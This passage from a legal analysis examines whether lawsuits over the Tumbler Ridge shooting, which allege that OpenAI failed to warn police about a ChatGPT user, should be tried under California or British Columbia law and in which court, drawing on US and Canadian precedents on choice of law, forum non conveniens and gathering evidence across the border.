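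OpenAI would answer, citing *McCann*, that it does business in the province and is entitled to the same protection as a local company. The comparison is imperfect because Oklahoma's legislature wrote its time limit for the construction industry, whereas British Columbia's limit on damages covers every careless driver and surgeon, and judges created it without any plan to attract investment. But Baja California's limit was not written for tourism either, and the court in *Hernandez* still counted tourism as a reason to apply it. The provincial legislature has also passed up chances to allow grief damages, which OpenAI could call a deliberate choice about how much defendants should pay for a death in the province.

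The families' best argument is that uncapped damages deter careless decisions in California wherever the victims live. A federal judge in Los Angeles accepted a similar argument in 1975, after a DC-10 airliner crashed near Paris and killed 346 people. The victims came from many countries, but the manufacturer had designed and built the plane in California. The judge applied California damages law to all their claims.

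That was a trial judge's ruling, so Corley does not have to follow it, but she must take account of a 2012 Ninth Circuit decision. Car buyers across the United States had accused Honda of misleading advertising. Honda's American headquarters were in California, but the court refused to apply the state's law to all the buyers. It held that the wrong occurred where the last event needed for liability took place, which was where each buyer saw the advertising and bought the car. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the last such event was the shooting.

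The families could answer that the Honda buyers received advertisements in their home states, whereas OpenAI's alleged wrong was sending nothing to Canada. That difference is real, but OpenAI probably still has a slight advantage on death damages because both the Honda decision and *Hernandez* favour the law of the place of injury.

The same arguments apply to Canada's cap on damages for pain and suffering, which would affect Maya Gebala. The judges who set the cap were worried about the burden on Canadian society. A judgment paid by a Californian company would not obviously add to that burden, although insurers might eventually charge Canadian customers more.

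### A duty to warn the police

It is unclear whether California and British Columbia law differ on the duty to warn. The two sides disagree about whether California imposes such a duty on OpenAI, and the law in British Columbia is also unsettled. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from the province, the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a man's plan to kidnap and kill prostitutes in Vancouver, but it did not hold that the psychiatrist had to.

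In 2006 the same court held that people who host a private party owe no duty to strangers whom a drunken guest injures on the road. It contrasted them with bars, which profit from selling alcohol and do owe that duty. The families could compare OpenAI to a bar because it earns money from its users and monitors their conversations for danger, so British Columbia law is not necessarily worse for them on this issue. A judge who decided that both laws led to the same result would apply California's.

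If the laws do conflict, one argument for California law is that a duty to warn regulates conduct, and the people whose conduct is at issue allegedly worked in San Francisco. California courts say that a place has the "predominant interest" in regulating conduct within its borders. OpenAI might also prefer California law. If California imposes no duty to warn, the company can argue that the state's policy is to leave its businesses free of one, wherever their users live.

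One argument for applying British Columbia law is that police in Canada would have received any warning from OpenAI and decided whether to visit the shooter's home. Canadian privacy law also governs when companies may pass on personal information in an emergency. In *McCann*, the plaintiff had also accused Foster Wheeler of failing to warn him, and the court observed that an effective warning would have had to reach him in Oklahoma.

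A 1976 decision of California's Supreme Court also supports this argument. A Nevada casino had served alcohol to a California couple, who drove home drunk and hit a motorcyclist in California. California law held bars liable for such accidents, but Nevada law did not. The court applied California law because the casino had advertised to Californians and could expect them to drive home. By the same logic, British Columbia law could determine what a company owes people there when it provides a chatbot to one of their neighbours.

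California law still seems more likely to govern the duty to warn. The alleged failure to warn happened in San Francisco, and the party asking for foreign law would have to show that applying it would make a difference.

### Punitive damages

The families' case for California law is strongest on punitive damages. The reasoning about deterrence in *Hurtado* suggests that California has an interest in punishing a California company for a reckless decision made there, although the case did not involve punitive damages. British Columbia has an interest in compensating its residents, and a punitive award goes beyond compensation.

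The federal appeal court in Chicago used this distinction in 1981, after a DC-10 crashed near the city's O'Hare airport and killed 273 people. It held that the victims' home states had no interest in whether the airline and the manufacturer paid punitive damages. The states where the companies had their headquarters and had allegedly misbehaved did have an interest, but their laws conflicted. The court applied the law of Illinois, where the plane crashed, which did not allow punitive damages for a death. OpenAI could cite that result, while the families could cite the court's reasoning, since OpenAI's headquarters and the alleged misconduct are both in California.

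OpenAI's best argument is that Canadian judges, following *Whiten*, deliberately keep punitive awards small. A company that offers a service in Canada could reasonably expect that restraint to apply to harm that occurs there. The families would respond that OpenAI's leaders also knew California law and worked under it every day.

Where the decision was made also matters under the US Constitution, whichever law Corley applies. The US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* that a state generally has no legitimate concern in punishing unlawful acts committed outside its territory. It is easier to argue that California is punishing conduct within its territory if OpenAI's leaders decided in San Francisco to keep silent than if the misconduct consisted mainly of ChatGPT's answers to a user in Tumbler Ridge.

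The estates of the dead have an additional problem because they can seek punitive damages under California's survival statute only if that statute applies to them.

### Do California's statutes reach Tumbler Ridge?

California courts presume that a state statute does not cover events outside California unless the legislature indicated otherwise. In a leading 1916 case, the state's Supreme Court held that California's workers' compensation scheme did not cover a salmon company's employee hurt in Alaska. This presumption is separate from the governmental interest test. If a California statute does not extend to the shooting, the judge has no California rule to compare with British Columbia's.

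The presumption could affect the wrongful-death, survival and Unfair Competition Law claims, which all depend on statutes. The plaintiffs need the Unfair Competition Law for their request that the court order OpenAI to change its safety practices. The presumption doesn't affect the basic law of negligence in the same way, because judges developed most of it.

Two California Supreme Court decisions show why it matters which act is treated as wrongful. In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), investors accused a Californian company of manipulating its share price. The court let investors sue under a California securities statute even if they were in other states, because the alleged manipulation had happened in California.

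In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), software trainers from Colorado and Arizona claimed overtime under the Unfair Competition Law for work they had done outside California. They pointed out that Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay it. The court held that this was not enough for the law to apply, because adopting a mistaken pay policy is not unlawful in itself and the unlawful act was the failure to pay for work done elsewhere.

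OpenAI would compare itself to Oracle. Nobody can sue over a careless decision until it injures someone, so OpenAI would argue that the decision in San Francisco was only a step towards a wrong completed in Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs would say their case is closer to *Diamond Multimedia*. Oracle could have adopted its policy and still paid the trainers, but once OpenAI's leaders had decided not to call, the alleged omission was complete without anyone in Canada doing anything more.

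The plaintiffs' argument for California law is good if they can prove that the decision was made in California. It is weaker for the parts of their case about how ChatGPT responded to the shooter, because she presumably read those responses in British Columbia. For the product liability claims, they would have to emphasise ChatGPT's design, which by their account also took place largely at OpenAI's California offices.

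If California's wrongful-death statute did not apply to the shooting, the families could still ask the San Francisco court to hear a claim under British Columbia's *Family Compensation Act*. They would keep their American jury and discovery but lose most of the extra compensation.

### What the two sides have told the court

The reported filings mention choice of law mostly in passing. In a motion to dismiss quoted in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "unique British Columbian interests outweigh California's generalized interest" in the cases. This wording resembles the governmental interest test, but the company was arguing about where the cases should be heard. A judge can keep a case in San Francisco and apply Canadian law, or decline to hear it even if California law would have governed part of it.

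According to Weichel, OpenAI also said that the shooting raises questions about "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools", which mainly concern what others did. If OpenAI asks a jury to blame a public body in British Columbia for part of the harm, the judge might apply the province's law to decide what that body should have done, and California's to decide what OpenAI should have done.

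Both sides have argued from California law on the duty to warn, in their dispute over the state's rule for psychotherapists. OpenAI has not necessarily given up the right to invoke British Columbia law on damages by doing so, because a defendant can argue that it would win even under the law its opponent prefers.

According to McIntyre, the individual plaintiffs told the court in their 5 November filing that British Columbia's rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. That is a reason to keep the cases in California only if Corley would apply different rules in San Francisco.

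The province's own suit complicates OpenAI's appeal to British Columbia's interests, because it does little to suggest that the provincial government wants Canadian limits to protect OpenAI. But the test considers the purposes of a place's laws, not what its government wants in a particular lawsuit, and the limits remain in force in British Columbia.

Corley does not have to decide all of this at once. In *Hurtado*, the judge held a separate trial on which country's measure of damages applied before anyone had decided who caused the crash. That was practical because the parties agreed on the facts. If OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of where its reviewers worked, Corley may want evidence of who made the decision and where before she chooses between the two laws.

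## When may an American court send a foreign plaintiff home?

Judge Corley can dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases under forum non conveniens if a court elsewhere is clearly the better place to hear them, even if the San Francisco court has jurisdiction and California law governs the cases. The defendant must show that another court is available and can offer the plaintiff an adequate remedy. It must also show that the reasons for holding the trial there are strong enough to override the plaintiff's choice of court.

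Federal judges developed this test without a statute, mainly in two Supreme Court decisions about a warehouse fire and a plane crash. In 2007 the Supreme Court added that a judge may dismiss a case under this test before settling a difficult question of jurisdiction. Corley could therefore dismiss the suits without finding out who owns OpenAI OpCo.

### A warehouse fire in Virginia

In *Gulf Oil Corp. v. Gilbert* (1947), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices upheld a federal trial judge's dismissal of a case even though the court had jurisdiction. The owner of a public warehouse in Lynchburg, Virginia, accused Gulf Oil of delivering gasoline so carelessly that an explosion and fire destroyed the building and his customers' goods. He could have sued in Virginia, but he sued for $365,529.77 in federal court in New York City, some 400 miles away. That court had jurisdiction because Gulf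 Oil did business in New York as well as in Virginia.

Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a plaintiff's choice of court "should rarely be disturbed" unless the balance is strongly in the defendant's favour. He named two groups of considerations, which federal judges still weigh:

- The private factors concern the two sides. They include how easily each can get at the evidence, whether the court can compel unwilling witnesses to attend, what it costs to bring willing ones, and whether the winner could enforce the judgment.
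- The public factors concern the court and the community around it. They include crowded courts, the burden on jurors who have no connection with the dispute, the local interest in deciding local controversies at home, and the difficulty of applying unfamiliar law.

Nearly all of these favoured Lynchburg. Everyone involved in the delivery lived in or near the town, and about 350 local people had stored goods in the building. Gulf Oil also wanted to bring in the local contractor that had delivered the gasoline, which it said it could not do in New York. The only reason the owner's lawyer gave for choosing New York was that a claim of almost $400,000 might "stagger the imagination" of a Lynchburg jury. Jackson found it strange to argue that the people whose custom had built the business could not judge its value.

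Today the warehouse case would move to Virginia. Congress gave federal judges the power to transfer cases between districts a year after the decision, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Forum Non Conveniens* explains. But a judge in San Francisco cannot transfer a case to Vancouver. She can only dismiss it and leave the plaintiffs to start again. The rule therefore matters mostly when the other court is abroad.

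### A plane crash in Scotland

In July 1976 a small charter plane crashed in the Scottish Highlands, killing the pilot and five passengers, all of them Scottish. Piper Aircraft had built the plane in Pennsylvania, and Hartzell had made the propellers in Ohio. A California court appointed Gaynell Reyno to represent the passengers' estates. She was the secretary of the lawyer bringing the case and had no connection with the victims or their families. She sued both manufacturers and admitted that she chose the United States because its law was more generous. Scottish law required proof of negligence and allowed relatives to claim only for lost support and companionship.

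Piper first asked the federal court in California to transfer the case to Pennsylvania, where it had made the plane. It then asked the Pennsylvania court to dismiss the case so that it could be heard in Scotland. The trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed, partly because it thought a judge could never dismiss a case if foreign law would be worse for the plaintiff. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court restored the dismissal.

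The justices rejected the appeals court's rule for practical reasons and concluded that less favourable law abroad should ordinarily count for little. Plaintiffs with a choice of courts usually pick the one whose law suits them best, so almost any dismissal would leave them with worse law. The rule would also require judges to work out which law each court would apply and compare the remedies, which forum non conveniens is partly meant to spare them. American courts, already very attractive to foreign plaintiffs, would become more crowded.

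The Supreme Court had reached a similar result in a Canadian dispute in 1932. Two ships had collided in American waters, and the Canadian owners of the lost cargo sued the Canadian owners of one ship in an American court, largely because American liability rules were better for them. The justices upheld the dismissal without deciding which country's law applied. That was an easier case to dismiss than a suit against a Californian company, because both sides were Canadian.

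*Piper* also explains why a foreign plaintiff's choice of court gets somewhat less weight than an American citizen's. When people sue where they live, a judge can reasonably assume that the place is convenient for them. A Scottish family suing in Pennsylvania has probably chosen it for some other reason. Nationality is only a rough guide to convenience, so foreign plaintiffs can strengthen their position by giving specific practical reasons for their choice, such as the location of important documents.

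In *Piper*, the design records were in the United States, while the wreckage and the witnesses to the pilot's training and the plane's maintenance were in Britain. The most important factor seems to have been that the manufacturers could not bring the pilot's estate, the plane's owner or the charter company into an American trial. If the pilot, the owner or the charter company had caused the crash and the plane had no defect, the manufacturers would owe nothing. The court accepted that Americans have an interest in deterring their manufacturers from selling defective products, but thought the extra deterrence from an American trial was "likely to be insignificant".

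Only seven justices took part, and four of them, a binding majority, joined the passages on foreign plaintiffs and on the balance of convenience. The other three would have decided only the point about less favourable law.

### When is a foreign remedy no remedy at all?

The Supreme Court left an exception for a foreign remedy so poor that it amounts to none. It cited as an example a case in which it was unclear whether any tribunal in Ecuador would hear the claims. The Ninth Circuit, whose published decisions bind Corley, has interpreted the exception narrowly.

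People in New Zealand generally cannot sue for compensation for an accidental injury. Instead, a public scheme pays their medical costs and 80% of their lost earnings, up to a weekly limit. In *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), New Zealanders who had survived a plane crash, and the families of some who had not, argued that their country had therefore "legislated tort law out of existence". Judge Richard Paez replied that a judge has to ask only whether the plaintiffs' country offers a remedy for their losses, not whether they could bring the same lawsuit there. Payments from a government agency were enough. The plaintiffs' lawyer had admitted that they were suing in America for the money, and Paez held that *Piper* ruled out that argument.

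Attacks on the quality of foreign courts rarely succeed either. A Filipino smoker who sued the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in Washington state complained that courts in the Philippines were corrupt and slow, and that their damages were too low. The trial judge accepted that those courts were inadequate, but Judge Margaret McKeown disagreed in *Tuazon v. R.J. Reynolds* (2006) because the smoker, himself a lawyer, could not describe a single instance he had seen. She knew of only two federal cases in which such an attack had succeeded. One concerned Bolivia, whose own justice minister had called its courts instruments of extortion, and the other India, where experts described average delays of 15 to 20 years.

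Nobody could plausibly make such accusations against the courts of British Columbia. The families would have to argue that the province's law gives them practically nothing for particular losses. That argument is harder to fit into the exception when the law compensates them for other losses.

### Three Ninth Circuit appeals

A defendant must show both that an adequate foreign court exists and that the private and public factors strongly favour dismissal. The defendant in *Tuazon* proved that there was an adequate foreign court, but lost because the factors did not favour dismissal strongly enough.

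*Lueck* arose from a crash in June 1995, when a commuter plane approaching Palmerston North, New Zealand, hit a hillside while the crew was trying to lower the landing gear by hand. The plane's ground warning system sounded four seconds before impact. Simulations suggested that it should have sounded at least 12 seconds earlier. The plaintiffs sued the makers of the plane and its equipment in Arizona, where Honeywell, one of the defendants, had made a component of the warning system. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

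The result depended more on who controlled the evidence than on how much of it was in each country. The manufacturers had the American documents and employees, and could bring them to a trial anywhere. New Zealand's government and the airline had much of the evidence about the crash, and an Arizona judge could not compel either to produce it. Arizona law also made each defendant responsible only for its own share of the fault, so a jury would have had to consider how badly the airline's crew had performed. California has a similar rule for pain and suffering damages, which gives OpenAI a comparable reason to want evidence about other people's conduct. The plaintiffs were also already suing the airline in New Zealand, so many witnesses would have had to testify twice.

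Nilo Tuazon had smoked Salem cigarettes in the Philippines for more than 40 years. In 2003, the year he was diagnosed with a chronic lung disease, he moved to Washington state, where he had relatives, and sued Reynolds for taking part in a worldwide conspiracy to hide the dangers of smoking. The trial judge kept the case, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. McKeown treated Tuazon as a local plaintiff because he lived in Washington, even though he was not an American citizen. Evidence of the alleged conspiracy was probably at the company's headquarters in North Carolina and elsewhere in the United States. Both sides expected Philippine law to apply, which favoured dismissal, but she held that this was not enough by itself.

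Reynolds was not at home in Washington, so after the *Daimler* decision of 2014 a court there probably could not hear a similar claim against it. That affects only *Tuazon*'s ruling on jurisdiction, and its ruling on forum non conveniens remains good law.

According to Justia's summary of *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), 25 members of the Achuar, an indigenous people of the Peruvian rainforest, accused Occidental's Peruvian subsidiary of contaminating their land and rivers. They and Amazon Watch, a Californian organisation, sued in Los Angeles County, where the subsidiary had its headquarters. The trial judge dismissed the case on the ground that Peru was a more suitable place to hear it, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal.

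The appeals court issued two versions of its opinion. In the first, from December 2010, Judge Kim Wardlaw wrote that Occidental had not shown Peru to be an adequate alternative, according to Courthouse News. The court revised this part in June 2011, and in the final version it accepted that Peru was adequate, according to Midpage, a legal research service. The Achuar still won, because the judges held that the trial court had given too little weight to Amazon Watch's choice of its home court, had balanced the factors badly, and should have considered attaching conditions to the dismissal. They also thought it had neglected California's interest in a case against a company based there.

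| | *Lueck* | *Tuazon* | *Carijano* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of injury | New Zealand | Philippines | Peru |
| Plaintiffs | New Zealanders | Filipino living in Washington state | Peruvians and a Californian organisation |
| Sued in the defendant's home state? | one defendant of several | no | yes |
| Trial judge | dismissed | kept the case | dismissed |
| Ninth Circuit | upheld | upheld | reversed |

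The clearest difference is that the two cases that stayed in America each had a plaintiff based where the case was filed. In *Carijano*, that plaintiff was Amazon Watch. Some of the Ninth Circuit's other judges dissented in 2012, objecting that the majority had let "the entire case stay in federal court" because of Amazon Watch without first deciding whether the organisation had any right to sue. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have no obvious equivalent. Even if one of them lived in California, the others have filed separate suits and could not simply rely on that person's residence.

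The judges also differed over how to assess the local interest in a case. In *Lueck*, Paez weighed Arizona's interest in a defective local product against New Zealand's and found it "slight" by comparison. McKeown wrote five years later that the question is only whether the chosen court has "an identifiable local interest in the controversy", even if another place has one too. California's interest in how a San Francisco company makes its decisions plainly meets McKeown's test, but a judge following Paez could still find British Columbia's interest much greater. Neither decision overruled the other, so each side can cite one.

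The table also shows how much depends on the trial judge. An appeals court reverses these decisions only if the judge clearly abused their discretion, such as by ignoring an important factor or weighing the factors unreasonably. So two judges could reach opposite conclusions on the same facts, and the Ninth Circuit might uphold both. Corley's assessment of the Tumbler Ridge evidence will probably matter more than any single precedent.

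She also does not have to decide first which place's law applies. Under *Lueck*, choice of law settles the matter only when an American statute requires a trial in the United States. The families rely on no such statute, so the prospect of applying foreign law is one of several public factors.

### Does it help to sue a company where it is based?

The families' closest precedent may be *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000), which began in the same San Francisco federal court. Baseball players from the Dominican Republic sued the San Francisco Giants and one of the team's scouts, alleging that the scout had demanded sex and money from them. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It acknowledged that a foreign plaintiff's choice of court gets less deference, but wrote that "less deference is not the same thing as no deference". It also called forum non conveniens an "exceptional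 tool to be employed sparingly", a phrase the federal trial court in Los Angeles has since repeated.

A later case from Los Angeles contrasts with *Lueck*, which also involved New Zealand. Elizabeth Flack badly cut her hand when a blender came apart in her New Zealand kitchen, and she sued the Californian companies behind it in California. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in December 2018, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter's *New Zealand Resident Injured by NutriBullet May Bring Products Liability Suit* (2019). Her claims included negligence, product liability and unfair competition, all of which the Tumbler Ridge families also allege. But her accident involved one person in her own home, with no airline, public inquiry or parallel lawsuit. In that respect, the Tumbler Ridge shooting is more like the New Zealand plane crash. Corley is also free to disagree with a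 trial judge in another district.

Suing a company in its home state doesn't guarantee that the case will stay there. Piper won dismissal from a court in its own state, and *Lueck* was dismissed from Arizona even though one of the defendants was at home there. But a home court has two advantages for a plaintiff. The defendant can't easily object to the travel, and its records and employees are usually nearby. The second advantage matters only if those records and employees are central to the case, so much depends on whether a jury in the Tumbler Ridge cases would spend most of its time on OpenAI's review of the account or on events in the town.

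Justia's *Ayco Farms, Inc. v. Rodriguez Ochoa* (2017) summarises a 2017 decision that favoured Mexico as the forum. Under that decision, a judge may compare the foreign court with the particular US court the plaintiff chose, not with the United States as a whole, so a plaintiff who sued OpenAI in Texas might get little credit for evidence in California.

In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, with one judge dissenting, set aside another San Francisco judge's dismissal of a lawsuit and sent the case back. Journalists in El Salvador had alleged that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, attacked their iPhones. The majority began with the deference due to an American citizen who sues at home, so this decision also gives limited help to plaintiffs who are all Canadian. It was a memorandum, which does not normally bind other judges.

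None of these defendants proposed Canada as the alternative. Canadian courts are harder to criticise than those of Peru or the Philippines, which helps OpenAI argue that the alternative court is adequate. But a trial in San Francisco is also less of a burden when the foreign witnesses mostly speak English and live on the same side of the continent. Even if Canadian courts are excellent, they may not be so much more convenient that a judge must prefer them.

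The judge may have to make that comparison with limited evidence. *Piper* does not require a defendant to name every foreign witness, because defendants often cannot interview people whom an American court has no power to summon. In a Philippine case brought in Oregon, the Ninth Circuit held in 2020 that the judge could decide the matter from the complaint and a sworn statement, without first allowing the plaintiffs discovery on jurisdiction. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may therefore have to explain why OpenAI's employees are important witnesses before questioning any of them.

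### Should companies be able to avoid their home courts?

Critics of forum non conveniens mainly object that it lets American companies avoid their home courts. Older cases had mostly involved outsiders. In the Canadian shipping case of 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis described the power to decline suits "between aliens or non-residents", but a Pennsylvania manufacturer in a Pennsylvania court is neither. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Piper*, wanted the lower court to reconsider whether Pennsylvania was an inconvenient place to try a claim that a Pennsylvania company had built a defective plane there. H2O's *Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno*, part of an online casebook, includes a question for law students about whether they find the majority persuasive on that point.

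Critics can add that the rule treats the two sides' motives differently. The *Piper* majority recognised that the manufacturers "may be engaged in reverse forum-shopping", meaning that they might want the case tried in Scotland because awards there are smaller, but it told judges ordinarily to ignore this. Yet the same opinion says that dismissal may be justified when a plaintiff has chosen a court only to take advantage of its law.

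Dismissal can also end a case in practice. The law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers whose clients' American cases had been dismissed in this way, and reported in 1987 that fewer than 4% of the cases had gone to trial abroad. The survey is old and small, and many cases that never reach trial end in a settlement. British Columbia also has lawyers who work on contingency and a firm that already knows the Tumbler Ridge families, so their prospects after a dismissal would be better than those of most plaintiffs in the survey. The low figure may still help explain why defendants fight so hard for dismissal, even though it is supposedly a question of convenience.

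Justice Hugo Black raised a different objection in 1947. He argued that Congress had told federal courts which cases to hear, and that judges should not turn plaintiffs away because another court was more convenient. He predicted that many cases would begin with a preliminary trial about convenience, and that "close and indistinguishable decisions" would leave plaintiffs guessing where to sue. He was at least partly right, since Reyno filed her suit in 1977 and the courts did not settle until December 1981 that it belonged in Scotland.

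Defenders of the rule reply that courts and jurors have limited time. The *Piper* majority thought the American interest in a Scottish accident could not justify the "enormous commitment of judicial time and resources" a trial would take. This argument is weaker in some courts than in others, and the judge in *Tuazon* said hers was not overburdened. It is stronger when the defendant has customers all over the world. If an American headquarters always guaranteed an American trial, San Francisco's judges and jurors could end up hearing injury claims from every country where people use the city's technology.

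The better reply is that other countries have an interest in deciding their own disputes. A court in Scotland knows more about Scottish flying conditions, and people there care more about the result. But foreign governments do not always agree. After a gas leak at the Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, the Indian government sued the American parent company in New York, arguing that India's courts could not cope with the litigation. Judge John Keenan dismissed the case in 1986, reasoning that those courts were capable of judging a disaster that had happened to India's own people. In 1989 the company settled with the government for $470 million, which many survivors considered far too low.

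Like India after Bhopal, British Columbia has sued an American company in an American court over deaths on its own soil. The Bhopal decision shows that a foreign government's preference does not decide where a case is heard. But British Columbia has not called its own courts inadequate. Its attorney general instead pointed to the place where OpenAI allegedly decided not to report the shooter. That location bears on convenience, which *Piper* allows a judge to weigh.

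## Do these cases belong in British Columbia or in California?

As of 5 December, no news outlet had reported a hearing or a ruling by Judge Corley on OpenAI's request to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia. The plaintiffs seem to have a slightly better case for staying in San Francisco, mainly because OpenAI allegedly made its decision there and because the province is suing there too, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

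### The filings so far

MLex reported OpenAI's first motion on 2 September, the day 30 survivors and witnesses filed their suits, so the motion presumably concerned the seven suits filed in April. Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported on 17 September that the company wanted any legal action over the deaths and injuries to take place in British Columbia. A day later, Weichel referred to dozens of motions, which suggests OpenAI had repeated the request in the new cases.

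The individual plaintiffs filed their opposition on 5 November. The San Francisco court's local rules normally give a party 14 days to oppose a motion and the other side 7 more to reply, so this dispute is moving more slowly than usual. OpenAI has probably replied by now, though no report describes a reply. Corley may hold a hearing or decide from the written arguments alone.

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman also asked her to throw out all 41 suits on free speech grounds, and argued that they had no duty to warn. McIntyre described this as OpenAI's latest attempt to stop a California court from hearing the cases. But a dismissal for forum non conveniens would let the plaintiffs sue again in British Columbia, while a dismissal on free speech or duty to warn would probably end their claims for good. A defendant may make both requests at once, though the plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI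 is asking a California judge to settle the central legal question in cases that it says British Columbia's courts are "best suited" to assess.

### Does British Columbia offer an adequate remedy?

OpenAI must show that a court in British Columbia is available to the plaintiffs, which should be easy. Gebala's lawyers sued the company there in March, and the province's two-year limit for such suits has not run out. The court would need power over every defendant, including Altman, who lives in California. Defendants in this position usually promise to accept the foreign court's authority. The news reports do not mention such a promise from OpenAI or Altman, but Corley could insist on one.

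The plaintiffs argue that British Columbia is not an adequate forum because its wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. Many parents who lost a child could indeed expect little more than that. But the argument is weak under Ninth Circuit precedent, because that court accepted even New Zealand's compensation scheme as adequate.

The argument also applies to few of the suits, because most of the plaintiffs survived the attack, and Canadian law does compensate people for mental injury. In *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), a British Columbia case, the Supreme Court of Canada restored an award of C$100,000 to a truck driver whose personality had changed after a road accident. No expert had diagnosed a recognised psychiatric illness, but the court accepted his friends' and relatives' descriptions of the change as sufficient evidence. The students and teachers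 who saw the shooting could seek damages on the same basis if they could first establish that OpenAI owed them a duty.

The estates of the dead children have a stronger argument, because they could recover almost nothing in British Columbia, which they might say amounts to no remedy. OpenAI would answer that the parents, who would inherit any award to the estate, have their own claim for the same death. Corley will probably accept that British Columbia is adequate for all the plaintiffs and move on to the evidence.

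### Which witnesses matter most?

OpenAI says that the victims, the shooter, police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the proof about what caused the shooting are in British Columbia, beyond the subpoena power of a California court. The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was based in California. Both statements may well be true, so Ninth Circuit judges look more at how important each witness is, and whether the witness would refuse to come, than at how many live in each place.

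OpenAI's list is weaker than it looks. The shooter is dead, and many of the surviving victims are plaintiffs, as are several teachers, a principal and the school district. Plaintiffs cannot easily refuse to testify or hand over records, because the judge could dismiss their case. Travel is also only a modest problem. Tumbler Ridge is about 1,200 miles from San Francisco, but many witnesses would also need a flight and a hotel for a trial in Vancouver, which is about 400 miles away.

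The remaining witnesses are the police, the doctors and counsellors, and anyone else who dealt with the shooter and is not suing. Their evidence bears on two issues, and OpenAI's objection is much stronger on one than on the other.

The first issue is whether a call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later. Someone would have to explain what the RCMP would have done with the information, including whether officers would have visited the house and what they could lawfully have done there. But the plaintiffs have to prove this link, so if nobody from the police will testify, that hurts their case before it hurts OpenAI's.

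The second issue is whether others share the blame. To have a jury assign part of the fault to the police, a clinic or a school, OpenAI would have to prove that they were careless, and it would need their records and staff to do so. This could make a trial in San Francisco unfair to OpenAI. How unfair depends on what those bodies knew about the shooter, and the parts of the motions that reporters have quoted don't cover that.

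OpenAI can also play down the plaintiffs' California witnesses. Like the manufacturers in the New Zealand plane crash case, it controls much of the American evidence, and it could promise to send its reviewers and their emails to Vancouver. The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI may be unable to send the most important reviewers, the two who allegedly disagreed with the company and urged a referral. They may have left OpenAI, or may leave before a trial, and a company cannot order a former employee to travel. A San Francisco court can summon them if they still live in the area.

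The plaintiffs made their claim about where the reviewers worked before questioning any of them, so it may be partly guesswork. OpenAI knows where they worked and could correct any error with a short sworn statement. If it has not done so, Corley may fairly assume the claim is roughly right.

### Getting evidence across the border

Neither court can simply summon an unwilling witness who lives in the other country. Each can ask the other's courts for help.

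An American judge does this with a letter rogatory, a formal request from one court to another. Canada has not joined the 1970 Hague treaty that many countries use for such requests, so a lawyer would take Corley's letter to the Supreme Court of British Columbia, which can order the witness to answer questions under oath. Canadian judges usually agree, out of respect for foreign courts, if the evidence is relevant and necessary and the party cannot get it another way. They are less willing to grant broad American requests for every document on a subject, and may narrow them.

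They can also refuse on grounds of public policy. In *Gulf Oil v. Gulf Canada* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada refused an American request for documents about an alleged uranium cartel because the Canadian government had prohibited their disclosure. No similar prohibition applies here. The RCMP's continuing investigation is the more likely obstacle. Under section 37 of the *Canada Evidence Act*, officials may object to disclosure that would harm a public interest, and they commonly do so to protect an investigation. But they could make the same objection in a British Columbia lawsuit, so moving the cases there would not guarantee that OpenAI gets the police file.

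A witness who testifies under a letter rogatory does not have to travel to San Francisco. The lawyers record the questioning, and the federal rules let them play the recording at trial if the witness is more than 100 miles from the court. OpenAI can reasonably object that a recording is a poor substitute for a police officer testifying in person. Live video would be better, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that a judge cannot compel people to testify that way if they live too far away to be summoned in person. Willing Canadian witnesses can travel to the trial, or testify by video with the judge's permission.

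If the cases went to British Columbia, the plaintiffs would have the opposite problem. Their main tool would be a section 1782 request to the San Francisco court. The leading case on such requests is *Intel v. AMD* (2004), in which the chipmaker AMD wanted documents from its rival Intel to support a complaint to European regulators. The US Supreme Court said that AMD did not have to prove it could have obtained the documents under European rules. It left the decision to the trial judge, who should consider not only whether the target is a party to the foreign case but also whether:

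- the foreign court would welcome the help;
- the request is an attempt to get around the foreign court's limits on gathering evidence;
- the request is too intrusive or burdensome.

The concern about getting around foreign limits could be a problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. British Columbia normally lets them question only one representative of each company, so OpenAI could argue that a request to question six of its employees would evade that limit. The plaintiffs could avoid this objection by first persuading a British Columbia judge to send the request, but that would require another hearing.

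| Evidence | Trial in San Francisco | Trial in British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal documents | ordinary discovery | ordinary discovery |
| Several current OpenAI employees | depositions | one representative per company; others with a judge's permission or through section 1782 |
| A former reviewer in California | subpoena | section 1782 |
| An unwilling doctor or police officer in British Columbia | letter rogatory | order of the court |
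| Police files | letter rogatory, unless officials object successfully | order of the court, unless officials object successfully |
| Students and teachers who are suing | available as plaintiffs | available as plaintiffs |

Both routes can take months and require a second set of lawyers. OpenAI can bear the delay and expense more easily than the plaintiffs can. The plaintiffs would also need foreign help to reach the people who allegedly committed the central wrong, while OpenAI would need it mainly for its defences.

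### Who could share the bill?

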